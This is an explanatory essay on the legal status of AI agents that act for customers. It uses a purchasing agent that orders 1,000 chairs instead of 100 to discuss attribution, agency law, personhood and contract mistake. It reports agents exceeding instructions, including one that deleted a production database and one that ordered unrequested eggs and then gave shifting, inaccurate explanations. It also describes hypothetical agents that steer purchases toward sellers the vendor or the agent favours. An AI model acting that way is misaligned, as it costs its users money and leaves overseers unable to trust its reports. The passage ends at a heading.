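# The legal status of AI agents that act for a customer, and the duty to keep human judgment in their decisions

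## What is an AI agent, and why does its legal status matter?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions in other computer systems, such as sending an email, placing an order, changing a record or deleting a file. Most of today's agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Experts have not agreed on a definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but the definitions in use are similar. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act as an agent. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a page for software developers, excludes systems that only answer questions.

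Since early 2025 Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have put agents into browsers and apps, according to *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford's AI policy institute, HAI. In October 2026 the DRCF, a group of four British regulators covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents as more people adopt them.

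An AI agent's legal status (tool, legal agent or person) matters mostly because it affects who pays when the agent exceeds its instructions. The law has old rules for human employees and brokers who do this, which determine who must honor the deal and who must cover the loss. Software cannot pay, so someone else has to.

### From instruction to order

Suppose a firm is furnishing an office, and an employee tells its purchasing agent to buy 100 chairs at up to $50 each. The agent orders 1,000, and the bill comes to $50,000 instead of $5,000.

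The order starts when the employee's instruction goes to the model, together with standing instructions from whoever set the agent up about what it is for, which suppliers it may use and what it must not do. Some agents also have a memory of earlier jobs. The model then writes a plan, perhaps to check the stockroom figures, search suppliers' catalogs, compare prices, fill a cart and pay.

The agent first interacts with the outside world when the model calls a tool, meaning a connection to another program. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which look things up in a database or on the web, from action tools, which send messages or update records. An agent would search a catalog with a data tool and make the purchase with an action tool. Some agents have no special connection to the shop and instead operate a web browser, clicking as a person would, which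 lets them do nearly anything a person could do there.

Each tool returns a result, the model reads it and picks the next step, and the loop repeats. It ends when the model delivers a final result, runs into an error or reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds. The employee then gets a report that the chairs have been ordered.

The extra zero could enter at almost any point. The model might misread the quantity, plan badly, or call the right tool with the wrong number. The mistake could also start with an agent other than the purchasing agent. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent outputs a made-up inventory figure and the agents after it reorder far too much stock.

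The amount of damage depends on both the range of actions open to the agent, which its tools and spending permissions determine, and its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide when and how to act. People often confuse the two. A purchasing agent that follows a rigid script has little autonomy, but it can still spend $50,000 if its payment tool has no spending limit. Enforcing the price limit in the employee's instruction would not have stopped the order for 1,000 chairs, because each chair cost no more than $50, but a limit on the total would have.

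The agent can also pause to ask the user, either because its designers require approval at a certain step or because the model finds the request unclear. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its programming agent, and sorted the reasons the agent stopped. In 35% of cases it was offering the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it was asking for approval before acting. These pauses are useful when the agent is unsure, but an agent that misreads a clear request, such as "100 chairs", may not detect any reason to ask.

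### Answers and actions

If the software had only written a memo recommending 1,000 chairs, someone at the firm would have had to accept the recommendation and place the order, and the order would plainly have been that person's act. British regulators make the same distinction between answering and acting in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, which describes generative AI as responding to queries and creating outputs, and agentic systems as carrying out actions that affect the world.

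Systems that produce only text or images can also do harm. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) lists invented facts, bias and defamation among the known harms. But Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law scholar, both at Georgia Tech, argue that these harms are less damaging because the systems are passive, and a human still has to interpret the output and act on it.

The legal questions get harder when an AI agent acts directly, without a human deciding whether to use its output. If an agent orders 1,000 chairs for a firm, no person there decided to buy them, so the law needs another reason to treat the order as the firm's own (lawyers call this step attribution). The order also affects someone outside the firm, because the furniture seller sees an ordinary purchase and may load the truck within the hour. And the firm may be unable to recall a payment or restore a deleted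 file, whereas it can throw away a bad memo.

Riedl and Desai call it the "errant tool problem" when an agent goes beyond its user's wishes. One of their examples is a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. A later case, also involving eggs, is closer to that of the chairs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, received 72 eggs that had never been on his shopping list. When Smith demanded an explanation, the agent first replied that it had no good answer and could find no note of why it chose that number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent conceded that it had added the eggs for no reason. A court can question a human buyer about what the buyer understood, but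 the agent's replies to Smith were of little use as evidence. One awkward detail is that, according to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself.

Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* describes a brief from a council of the ACM, a computing society. The brief cites an agent that deleted a company's entire production database. According to the brief, no existing case law settles whether the model's maker, the company that deployed the agent or the end user is responsible for such harm.

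Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface for developers, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The typical case was an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to reverse, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents that buy things take irreversible actions.

### The parties, and two meanings of "agent"

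The chair order involves three parties. The vendor, which EU law calls a "provider", supplies the AI agent or the model behind it. The customer is the person or business the agent acts for, here the furnishing firm. EU law calls a business customer a "deployer". The third party is anyone else the agent deals with or affects, here the furniture seller.

"The vendor" may be several companies. IMDA distinguishes the developer of the model, the provider of the agent built on it, and the suppliers of the tools that connect the agent to other systems. A customer can also build its own agent on someone else's model, which makes it harder to blame a supplier when the agent goes wrong.

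The word "agent" causes confusion because computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the two meanings. It takes the computing definition from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, where an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent selects the action that it expects to score best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This definition does not require a person, a promise or a contract.

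In law, agency is a relationship between persons. Desai and Riedl take their definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law. Two persons, the principal and the legal agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The legal agent can then change the principal's legal position. For example, if an employee with authority to buy furniture signs for 100 chairs, the employer owes the price. Desai and Riedl describe agents in computing as tools that extend what a person can do, whereas legal agency extends the principal's legal personality.

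A legal agent can also lose money by exceeding its authority. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who allows $100 for an overnight delivery and a human agent who spends $150. If the extra spending falls outside the agent's authority, the agent must cover the $50. By the same reasoning, a human buyer who ordered 900 extra chairs might face a claim for $45,000. Software never agreed to anything and has no money, so the threat of liability does not restrain it.

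Some of the ideas carry over. Both fields have to deal with incomplete instructions, since no principal or programmer can spell out every limit in advance. But the two authors think computing falls short in dealing with people outside the relationship. Its standard model includes only a programmer or user and an agent, with no place for the furniture seller. It also neglects loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but picks the $450 offer because the agent's vendor has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. With an AI agent, the company behind the software may gain from the choice, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

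### What the chair order leaves open

The first question is whether the firm's contract with the seller binds it to pay for 1,000 chairs, only the 100 it wanted, or none. The answer may depend on what the seller knew and what the firm had allowed its agent to do.

If the firm does have to pay, it will try to recover the money from the vendor, and how much it recovers depends heavily on their contract. A warranty is a promise that a product will meet a stated standard, for example that it will work as its documentation describes. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal claims. A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other. A usage policy contains the vendor's rules on permitted uses, which the main contract makes binding on the customer. A firm might prove that the agent failed to meet its warranty and still recover only $1,000 of a $45,000 overspend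 because of a liability cap. IMDA advises organizations to check their contracts for performance guarantees and similar terms before they deploy an agent, and to reconsider the project if those terms leave gaps that are too large.

Then there is the firm's own conduct. Should someone have approved the order before it went out?

### Approval, supervision and audit

A person can check an agent's work at different moments, and rules that call for "human oversight" do not always specify when.

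Approval comes before the action. The agent prepares the order but sends it to the seller only after an employee confirms 1,000 chairs for $50,000. Under supervision, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. This would prevent the order only if the person happened to be looking just before it went through. An audit comes afterwards, when an accountant reviews the month's purchases and finds a bill ten times too large. By then it is too late to prevent the order, though the audit may help the firm cancel it, return the chairs or fix the agent.

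Real systems mix these. IMDA describes a range from human approval of every step, through approval of significant steps or only critical ones, to no approval, where people may audit the agent's actions later. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) offers a similar scale for consumers. It runs from an agent that fills the cart and lets the user decide to one that compares, books, pays and forwards the invoice in one run, within a budget and with a switch to shut it off. Stanford HAI notes that an agent's place on such a scale is a design choice. The developer, the business that deploys the agent or the end user may make that choice, and who made it will matter when they later argue about who was at fault for a missing check.

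Published advice is largely consistent on which actions need approval. IMDA lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible steps such as payments and permanent deletions, and behavior that looks unusual. It also suggests letting users set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The chair order would have needed approval under at least one of these criteria. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, from May 2026, added rules on human approval for autonomous systems in physical spaces, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. OpenAI also recommends human oversight of payments, large refunds and canceled orders, but only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. A customer that follows OpenAI's advice will therefore stop reviewing each order at some point.

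Users of Claude Code already behave this way. The product asks for approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to supervising the agent. That seems fair for programmers who watch their own screens, but an office manager may not watch a purchasing agent as closely. In Anthropic's wider sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That figure includes much more than approval, and it relies on Claude's own assessment of each call.

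The payments industry has begun to build the records that audits depend on. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, creates records that can show what information each participant saw if someone later disputes a transaction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. The firm with 1,000 chairs could use such a record to reconstruct the order, but it would still need a legal rule to determine who pays for the other 900.

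## Is an AI agent a tool, a legal agent or a person?

American common law currently treats the software that ordered 1,000 chairs as a tool. Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency reads: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a means of doing something, like a telephone or an order form. On this view, the furnishing firm placed the order itself, much as if an employee had typed an extra zero on the seller's website. Judges and state legislatures rely on the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

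Some scholars think the law should treat an AI agent more like a human legal agent, and a few think the law should recognize it as a person. People in this debate often confuse the software's legal status with that of the vendor that runs it. The software is almost certainly not a legal agent today, but the vendor might be, and that possibility matters more to a customer trying to recover $45,000.

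### The case for calling it a tool

Only a person can be a principal or a legal agent, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020). For this purpose, section 1.04 counts as persons individuals, governments, and organizations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. Software lacks that capacity, so it cannot own a bank account or answer a lawsuit.

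In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, finds the Restatement's position less settled than it looks. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. The comment cites only one article in support, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and none of the earlier scholars who wanted to treat computers like human agents. Sommer thought a programmed machine simply responds to its programming. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared software agents in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt argues that such descriptions are out of date because AI agents choose their own steps and can withhold information from their users.

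Kolt is right about the fax machine. But if the rule depends on legal capacity, better software does not change an AI agent's legal status, because only lawmakers or courts can grant that capacity.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, defended the tool view at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. According to *A view from DC* (2026), by Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Ferguson described human-like language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool, and that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan concludes that Ferguson's position creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies would need logs of who authorized a task, what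 permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is a columnist's prediction, as Ferguson announced no such rule and said that this was not the time for new laws.

Ferguson's example covers only the easy case, where the tool does what it was told. But the purchasing agent was told to buy 100 chairs and ordered 1,000, so holding the firm responsible for the other 900 takes a further argument. The best one is that the firm, unlike the furniture seller, could have prevented the mistake. It chose the software, connected it to a payment account and could have capped its spending.

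Calling the software a tool also leaves open whose tool it is. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, discusses an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. The court held that when Perplexity's shopping assistant visits Amazon's site, the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the assistant works through a browser on the customer's own machine. The court did not decide whether a vendor with more control over its agent might be the one accessing them. Many agents now run on their vendors' servers, so courts will face that question again.

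The tool view leaves a gap when a law depends on what someone intended. Suppose the purchasing agent, looking for a better price, breaks into a supplier's database. The main US hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. The employee who asked for chairs did not intend the break-in, and the software is not a person. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing in the fall of 2026. Ohm agreed that what agents do is not independent of their creators, but testified that hacking laws are poorly suited to extending liability to agents.

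### Borrowing from agency law

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to close this gap. The two Yale law professors point out that free speech, copyright and criminal law often make liability depend on intention. Because AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, a company could escape liability by using one. Ayres and Balkin would have courts apply objective standards instead, such as whether someone took reasonable care, and presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. (Singapore's highest court took another route in *Quoine v. B2C2*, where it looked to the knowledge of the programmer.)

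Desai and Riedl criticize the presumption for treating programs like people, but Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs, not on the programs themselves. By their test, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

The security expert Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion with less theory. He writes in *AI and Liability* (2026) that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. If a company's human agent signs contracts in its name, the contracts bind the company. Schneier's main argument is that if a business could disown its software's mistakes but not its employees', it would have a reason to replace the employees with software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to disown its chatbot by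 calling it a separate legal entity, and lost.

Chopra and White go further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They see agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency law as software becomes more autonomous. They also argue that sufficiently independent software should eventually become a legal person.

A human purchasing manager agrees to do the job, works under the employer's control, owes the employer loyalty and care, and can be sued. How well the analogy holds depends on whether each of these is also true of an AI agent.

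**Consent.** The firm consents to the arrangement when it switches the agent on. The software cannot consent to anything, and Desai and Riedl argue that this alone means agency law cannot explain the relationship. The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because consent matters most to a human agent, who takes on duties by agreeing to serve. The furniture seller cares about what the firm authorized and will rarely ask whether the buying agent agreed to act.

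**Control.** A principal can give new instructions at any time and can end the relationship. A customer can usually do both with an AI agent, but other parties also instruct the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, explains that the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who builds a product on it all shape its behavior before the user gives it any instructions. Stocker and Lehr call such parties "shadow principals" and include advertisers among them. When these parties' instructions conflict with the customer's, the customer's may be overridden. Desai and Riedl explain that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models ranks the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. An employer would not really control a human employee who put a supplier's wishes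 above the employer's.

**Fiduciary duty.** A legal agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty, so it must put the principal's interests first. According to Kolt, this means the agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for other ends. A vendor can train software to behave this way, but *Agents Aren't Agents* objects that such programming does not give the software a legal duty, because nothing happens to the software if it fails.

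The duty to inform the principal is also hard to apply to AI agents. A human agent must pass on material facts that the agent knows or should know, but Kolt notes that researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

**Ability to be sued and to pay.** The analogy fails here because software has no money or license to lose. A vendor could program an agent to protect the agent's own funds, but Matthew Oliver, a writer Kolt cites, finds this ironic. Such an agent would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, and agency law exists largely to control such conflicts.

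Applying agency law directly could make matters worse. A principal is generally not liable for an agent's acts beyond the authority it gave or appeared to give. The injured party can then turn to a human agent, but may have no one to hold liable if the agent is software. The law scholar Simon Chesterman, also quoted by Kolt, concludes that agency stops being useful where AI speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Oliver adds that liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal exercises. A business might therefore reduce its exposure to liability by supervising its software less, although the law should encourage closer supervision.

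Kolt avoids most of these problems by using agency law as an "analytic lens" and not as a set of rules. Used this way, agency law helps identify what can go wrong when one party acts for another: the agent may know more than the principal, exceed its authority, serve someone else or hand the job to a subagent. For liability, Kolt suggests a different test, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For the chair order, that would mean comparing the firm's ability to set a spending cap with the vendor's ability to test how often its agent misreads quantities.

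### Preventing the harms by design

Desai and Riedl also reject the idea that software can be a legal agent, but they use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against. They argue that an AI agent needs limits on what it can do (from the rules on authority), must report to its user (from the duty to inform), and must not favor someone else (from the duty of loyalty).

In some respects software is easier to control than a person. An employer can order an employee to report every purchase, but the employee can lie or forget. A developer can build the reporting into the system, which leaves an AI agent little ability to avoid it. Other companies also have some control over an agent, because it depends on their systems. Many agents act through APIs (application programming interfaces), sets of commands that one program makes available to others. A seller can set its API to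 refuse any order that comes without proof of identity.

These controls work better against impostors than against honest mistakes. The seller's system can confirm that the order for 1,000 chairs comes from the firm's account and that the payment is good, but it has no way to detect that the firm wanted only 100. Confirmation steps can also fail. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask before any significant or irreversible action, yet the reporter who received the $31 eggs said the agent bought them without asking.

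Disloyalty is harder to prevent by design because it may not look like a malfunction. It can also occur without a deal between the vendor and a seller. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350 for one with all the right features, though another shop sells the identical model for $300. It chooses the more expensive shop because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, and the agent's training favors such values. The purchase is under budget, and the user may be happy with it. But a human buyer who spent an extra $50 of an employer's money on a cause the employer had never mentioned would be expected to explain why.

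Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the user, and disclosure to third parties that they are dealing with an AI agent. Loyalty would need limits. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that software with undivided loyalty to its user would carry out illegal orders. To address this danger, *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Agency law already sets this limit for human agents, who need only follow lawful instructions.

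The proposal's weak point is enforcement. Desai and Riedl describe it as "soft law", meaning expectations that a government does not directly enforce. But the vendor responsible for making an agent loyal to its customer may profit when it isn't. Desai and Riedl mention Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales. A company with that kind of income is unlikely to train its agent to ignore commissions unless customers or regulators can hold it to a duty of loyalty.

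### Is the vendor the customer's legal agent?

The obstacles that keep software from being a legal agent mostly don't apply to the company behind it. A vendor can consent, owe duties, be sued and pay damages. The lawyer Diana Stern and Dazza Greenwood, who leads research on AI transaction systems at Stanford's CodeX center, tell vendors in a heading, "Your Transactional Agent Is Not A Legal Agent, But You Might Be." They use "transactional agent" to mean an AI agent that spends money or makes contracts.

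Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think that a principal-agent relationship may exist when a company operates such an agent for a customer, and they stress the "may". The customer would argue this in court to hold the company liable, and the judge would consider, among other things, how the customer set up the agent and what the terms of service provided. The parties need no explicit agreement, because their conduct can imply an agency relationship.

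*Agents Aren't Agents* gives three examples that help to show when a person who relies on an AI agent has a legal agent. In the first, a new author hires LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch the book to hundreds of publishers. LitAI may well be the author's legal agent, just as if its staff had written the emails. In the second, a traveler tells an airline's own AI agent to find a seat under $300. That agent works for the airline, and the traveler is a third party, however helpful the software seems. In the third, a programming agent updates its user's blog under the user's name. According to the paper, this creates no agency relationship because the programming agent does not act in its own name.

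The last example is debatable, since human assistants also write under their employers' names. But the examples show why a vendor's label for its product does little to settle the product's legal status. The firm with the chairs would have a stronger case against a purchasing service that runs the agent on its own servers and advertises that it buys on customers' behalf than against a company that only supplied a model, which the firm then built into its own system.

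The main dispute is likely to be over control. The customer can direct each purchase, but it cannot tell the vendor how to train its model or whose instructions to rank first. A vendor would argue that it sells a standard service to everyone and takes orders from nobody. Wu, writing about hacking law, suggests a way around this difficulty, which is to treat the company behind the code as the party that can hold and exceed delegated authority. Wu would then have a court consider whom the agent was acting for. On this view, a vendor that acts only to carry out the user's task shares the user's permission to enter a website, but loses that permission if it uses the visit for its own purposes.

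Vendors can also be legal agents of their business customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim against the maker of hiring software as an agent of the employers that used it.

If a purchasing service is the firm's legal agent, it owes the firm a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. Under the duty of loyalty, a service that takes a commission for steering the firm to a more expensive furniture seller must disclose the deal and get the firm's consent, or the firm can claim the money back. That duty doesn't cover a misread number that adds an extra zero, because the service's vendor gains nothing from the mistake. For that, the firm would rely on the duty of care, which requires the competence that similar agents normally show. The firm would have to prove what level of competence is normal for AI purchasing agents, and so far there is little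 agreed practice to compare with.

The parties can change many of these duties by contract. Stern and Greenwood expect some vendors to describe themselves as independent contractors, which is safer for them if the facts support the description. Others may accept certain fiduciary duties because customers will trust them more. A vendor could also pay another company to act as the legal agent, as some online sellers already pay a "merchant of record" to take on some of the liability for what they sell.

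### Should the software be a person?

Corporations are not human, but the law made them persons because it was useful to have a single body that could own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Supporters of personhood for AI see a similar use. Several companies may have contributed to an AI agent's mistake, and an injured seller would find it simpler to sue the agent itself, provided it had money or insurance.

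In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

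The idea of legal personhood for AI agents lost its appeal largely because of insurance. Requiring the vendor or the customer to carry insurance gives the injured seller the same money without creating a new kind of person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes the broader version of this argument. It separates an AI system's legal status from attribution, and proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat the system's conduct as intentional. It concludes that attribution achieves the practical results that supporters want from personhood.

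The comparison with corporations is also weaker than it seems. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), reviews two thousand years of non-human legal persons, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent, by contrast, can act itself but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is in charge of it. Making it a legal person would give it that status but would not put an identifiable human in charge.

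Desai and Riedl fear that personhood would also shield companies from liability. A vendor could put each agent in its own legal shell with little money in it, so the seller of the chairs could win a judgment but collect little or nothing. They see Air Canada's defense as an early attempt to avoid liability this way and expect more companies to try it.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue for personhood on different grounds. In *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025), they propose economic rights for future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They argue that an AI able to own property and make enforceable contracts would have reasons to cooperate and produce. The argument depends on the AI having goals of its own, and Kolt found limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests. The argument is of little use to a firm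 whose software misread a number, though it will deserve more attention if that evidence becomes strong.

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of "person" in 2023. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Laws like these would defeat a defense like Air Canada's, but they don't determine whether the customer, the vendor or the seller pays for the extra chairs.

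### What each answer would change

The $45,000 overspend would lead to a different dispute under each answer.

| If the law treats... | Does the firm owe for 1,000 chairs? | Where could the firm recover its loss? |
|---|---|---|
| the software as a tool | Probably, because the order is the firm's own act, unless contract law excuses the mistake | From the vendor, under their contract or product liability law |
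| the software as a legal agent | Only if the order was within the authority the firm gave or appeared to give | Not from the software, which has no money |
| the vendor as the firm's legal agent | Only if the order was within the authority the firm gave the vendor or appeared to give it | From the vendor, for breach of the duty of care or loyalty, subject to its terms |
| the software as a person | Only if the software was buying for the firm and not for itself | From the software's own assets or insurance, if it has any |

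A court could accept that an AI agent is a tool and still find that the vendor is a legal agent. A human broker who places a client's order through a trading program remains the client's broker, and the program remains a tool. The two findings need different evidence. The firm can use its own logs to show what the employee asked for and what spending limits were in place. To prove disloyalty, the firm would need records of the vendor's hidden instructions to the AI agent and the vendor's deals with sellers, and the vendor holds those records.

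## When is a customer bound by a contract the agent made?

The furnishing firm will usually have to pay for all 1,000 chairs unless the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. American law, a United Nations model law and a leading case from Singapore all point to roughly this answer, but they differ on how much the seller must have known.

To decide whether a customer is bound, lawyers first work out whose order it was (attribution), and then whether that person can escape the contract because of a mistake. Legislators dealt with attribution more than 20 years ago, for software much simpler than today's AI agents. They mostly left mistakes to ordinary contract law, which judges had developed for people who misread and mistype.

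### Whose order was it?

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Under two American statutes, a party can't avoid a contract by arguing that software produced the offer or the acceptance and so no human agreed to it.

The federal law is the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, known as E-SIGN. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing it at the time. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. E-SIGN prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." E-SIGN has no rule for deciding whose action it was, so state law mostly governs that question.

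The state rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has enacted some version of it. UETA covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Under section 9, an electronic order is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. In one example from the comments, a computer sends out a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures. The order is attributable to the computer's owner, just as it would be if an authorized employee had typed it.

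Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. On this view, the firm showed its intention when it put the purchasing agent to work, even though nobody there chose the number 1,000.

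The drafters were thinking of software that stays within its preset programming, which is a poor description of an agent that plans its own steps. But the comments to UETA anticipate that programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they leave courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. The firm would have a weak argument that an order for ten times the right number was not its act, because what matters under section 9 is whose tool sent the order, not whether the tool worked properly.

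So the order for 1,000 chairs is the firm's. But under section 9, whether the firm owes $50,000 depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

### Escaping a mistaken order in the United States

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits a record to the other. It gives special relief in two situations. The one open to businesses requires the parties to have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. If only one party followed the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The comments confirm that this applies to machine errors as well as human ones. Suppose the firm and the seller had agreed that the seller would send back any order above 200 chairs for confirmation. If the seller skipped that step and shipped 1,000, the firm could avoid the order. A customer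 who buys through an ordinary shop website is unlikely to have such an agreement.

The comments also contain an example that closely resembles the chair order. A buyer sends an order for 100 widgets, and the buyer's own computer system changes it to 1,000. The comments call this a "change", as opposed to an "error", where the buyer types 1,000 by accident. The example shows that section 10 covers such a case, but it is of limited help to the firm, because without a security procedure the section refers the dispute to the parties' contract and the law of mistake. The purchasing agent may also have misread its instructions before it sent the seller anything. The error would then not have occurred in transmission, and the law of mistake would apply anyway.

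The usual American statement of the law of mistake is in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary by the same institute that wrote the Restatement of Agency. A party who alone was mistaken can avoid the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially affected the deal, and if that party did not bear the risk of it. That party must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

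If the seller knew that the firm's usual order was 100, the firm has a fair case. "Reason to know" does not require proof that the seller noticed the mistake, and an order ten times the normal size would lead many sellers to check with the buyer. The seller could answer that companies grow and move into larger offices. Other details would then matter, such as whether the delivery address was clearly too small for 1,000 chairs.

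If the seller did not know the usual quantity, the firm would have to show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. That would be difficult, because the seller is offering usable chairs at a normal price. The firm should call the seller before the truck leaves, because American courts have been more willing to release contractors from bids with arithmetic errors when the contractor reported the error before the other side relied on the bid.

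In either case the seller can argue that the firm bore the risk. A court may place a risk on one party when that is reasonable, and this firm let software spend its money without a limit on the total. If the firm succeeds in arguing mistake, it escapes the whole contract and not just the extra 900 chairs, although the two businesses would probably agree to keep the order for 100.

### Can consumers undo errors by their own agents?

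The other special rule, section 10(2), lets an individual escape an erroneous order if the electronic agent on the other side gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the error, return the goods or follow the seller's reasonable instructions for them, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

The wording covers only errors "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", so it does not cover a mistake by the consumer's own AI agent. The Arizona Legislature enacted the same words in *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. A shopper who types 12 instead of 2 into a store's automated checkout may qualify. A shopper whose own AI agent orders 12 by mistake does not, because the individual did not make the error and the agent was not the store's. The official comment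 on section 10 confirms this. It classes an error by an electronic agent as a "system error", which falls under the security-procedure rule or the law of mistake.

A consumer who gave the agent a wrong instruction is in a slightly better position, because the consumer made the error personally. The rest of the section does not fit a further argument the consumer might make, that the agent belongs to its vendor and so to "another person". The person whose electronic agent the individual dealt with must receive the notice and take back the goods, but the vendor of a shopping agent did not supply them.

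The closest case is one where the agent fills the cart and a human checks out, as Matt Smith apparently did with 72 unwanted eggs. Someone who clicks "buy" without noticing the eggs has arguably made a personal error in dealing with the store's system. But a final page that lists the order gives the buyer a chance to correct the error, and under the comments, such a confirmation screen is enough to defeat the right. The buyer would also lose the right by eating the eggs.

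The drafters' purpose is also a reason not to extend the rule by analogy. They wanted to encourage whoever uses the machine to build in safeguards, and in 1999 they expected that user to be the shop. When the consumer uses the machine, the same reasoning favors safeguards on the consumer's side.

### The United Nations model law

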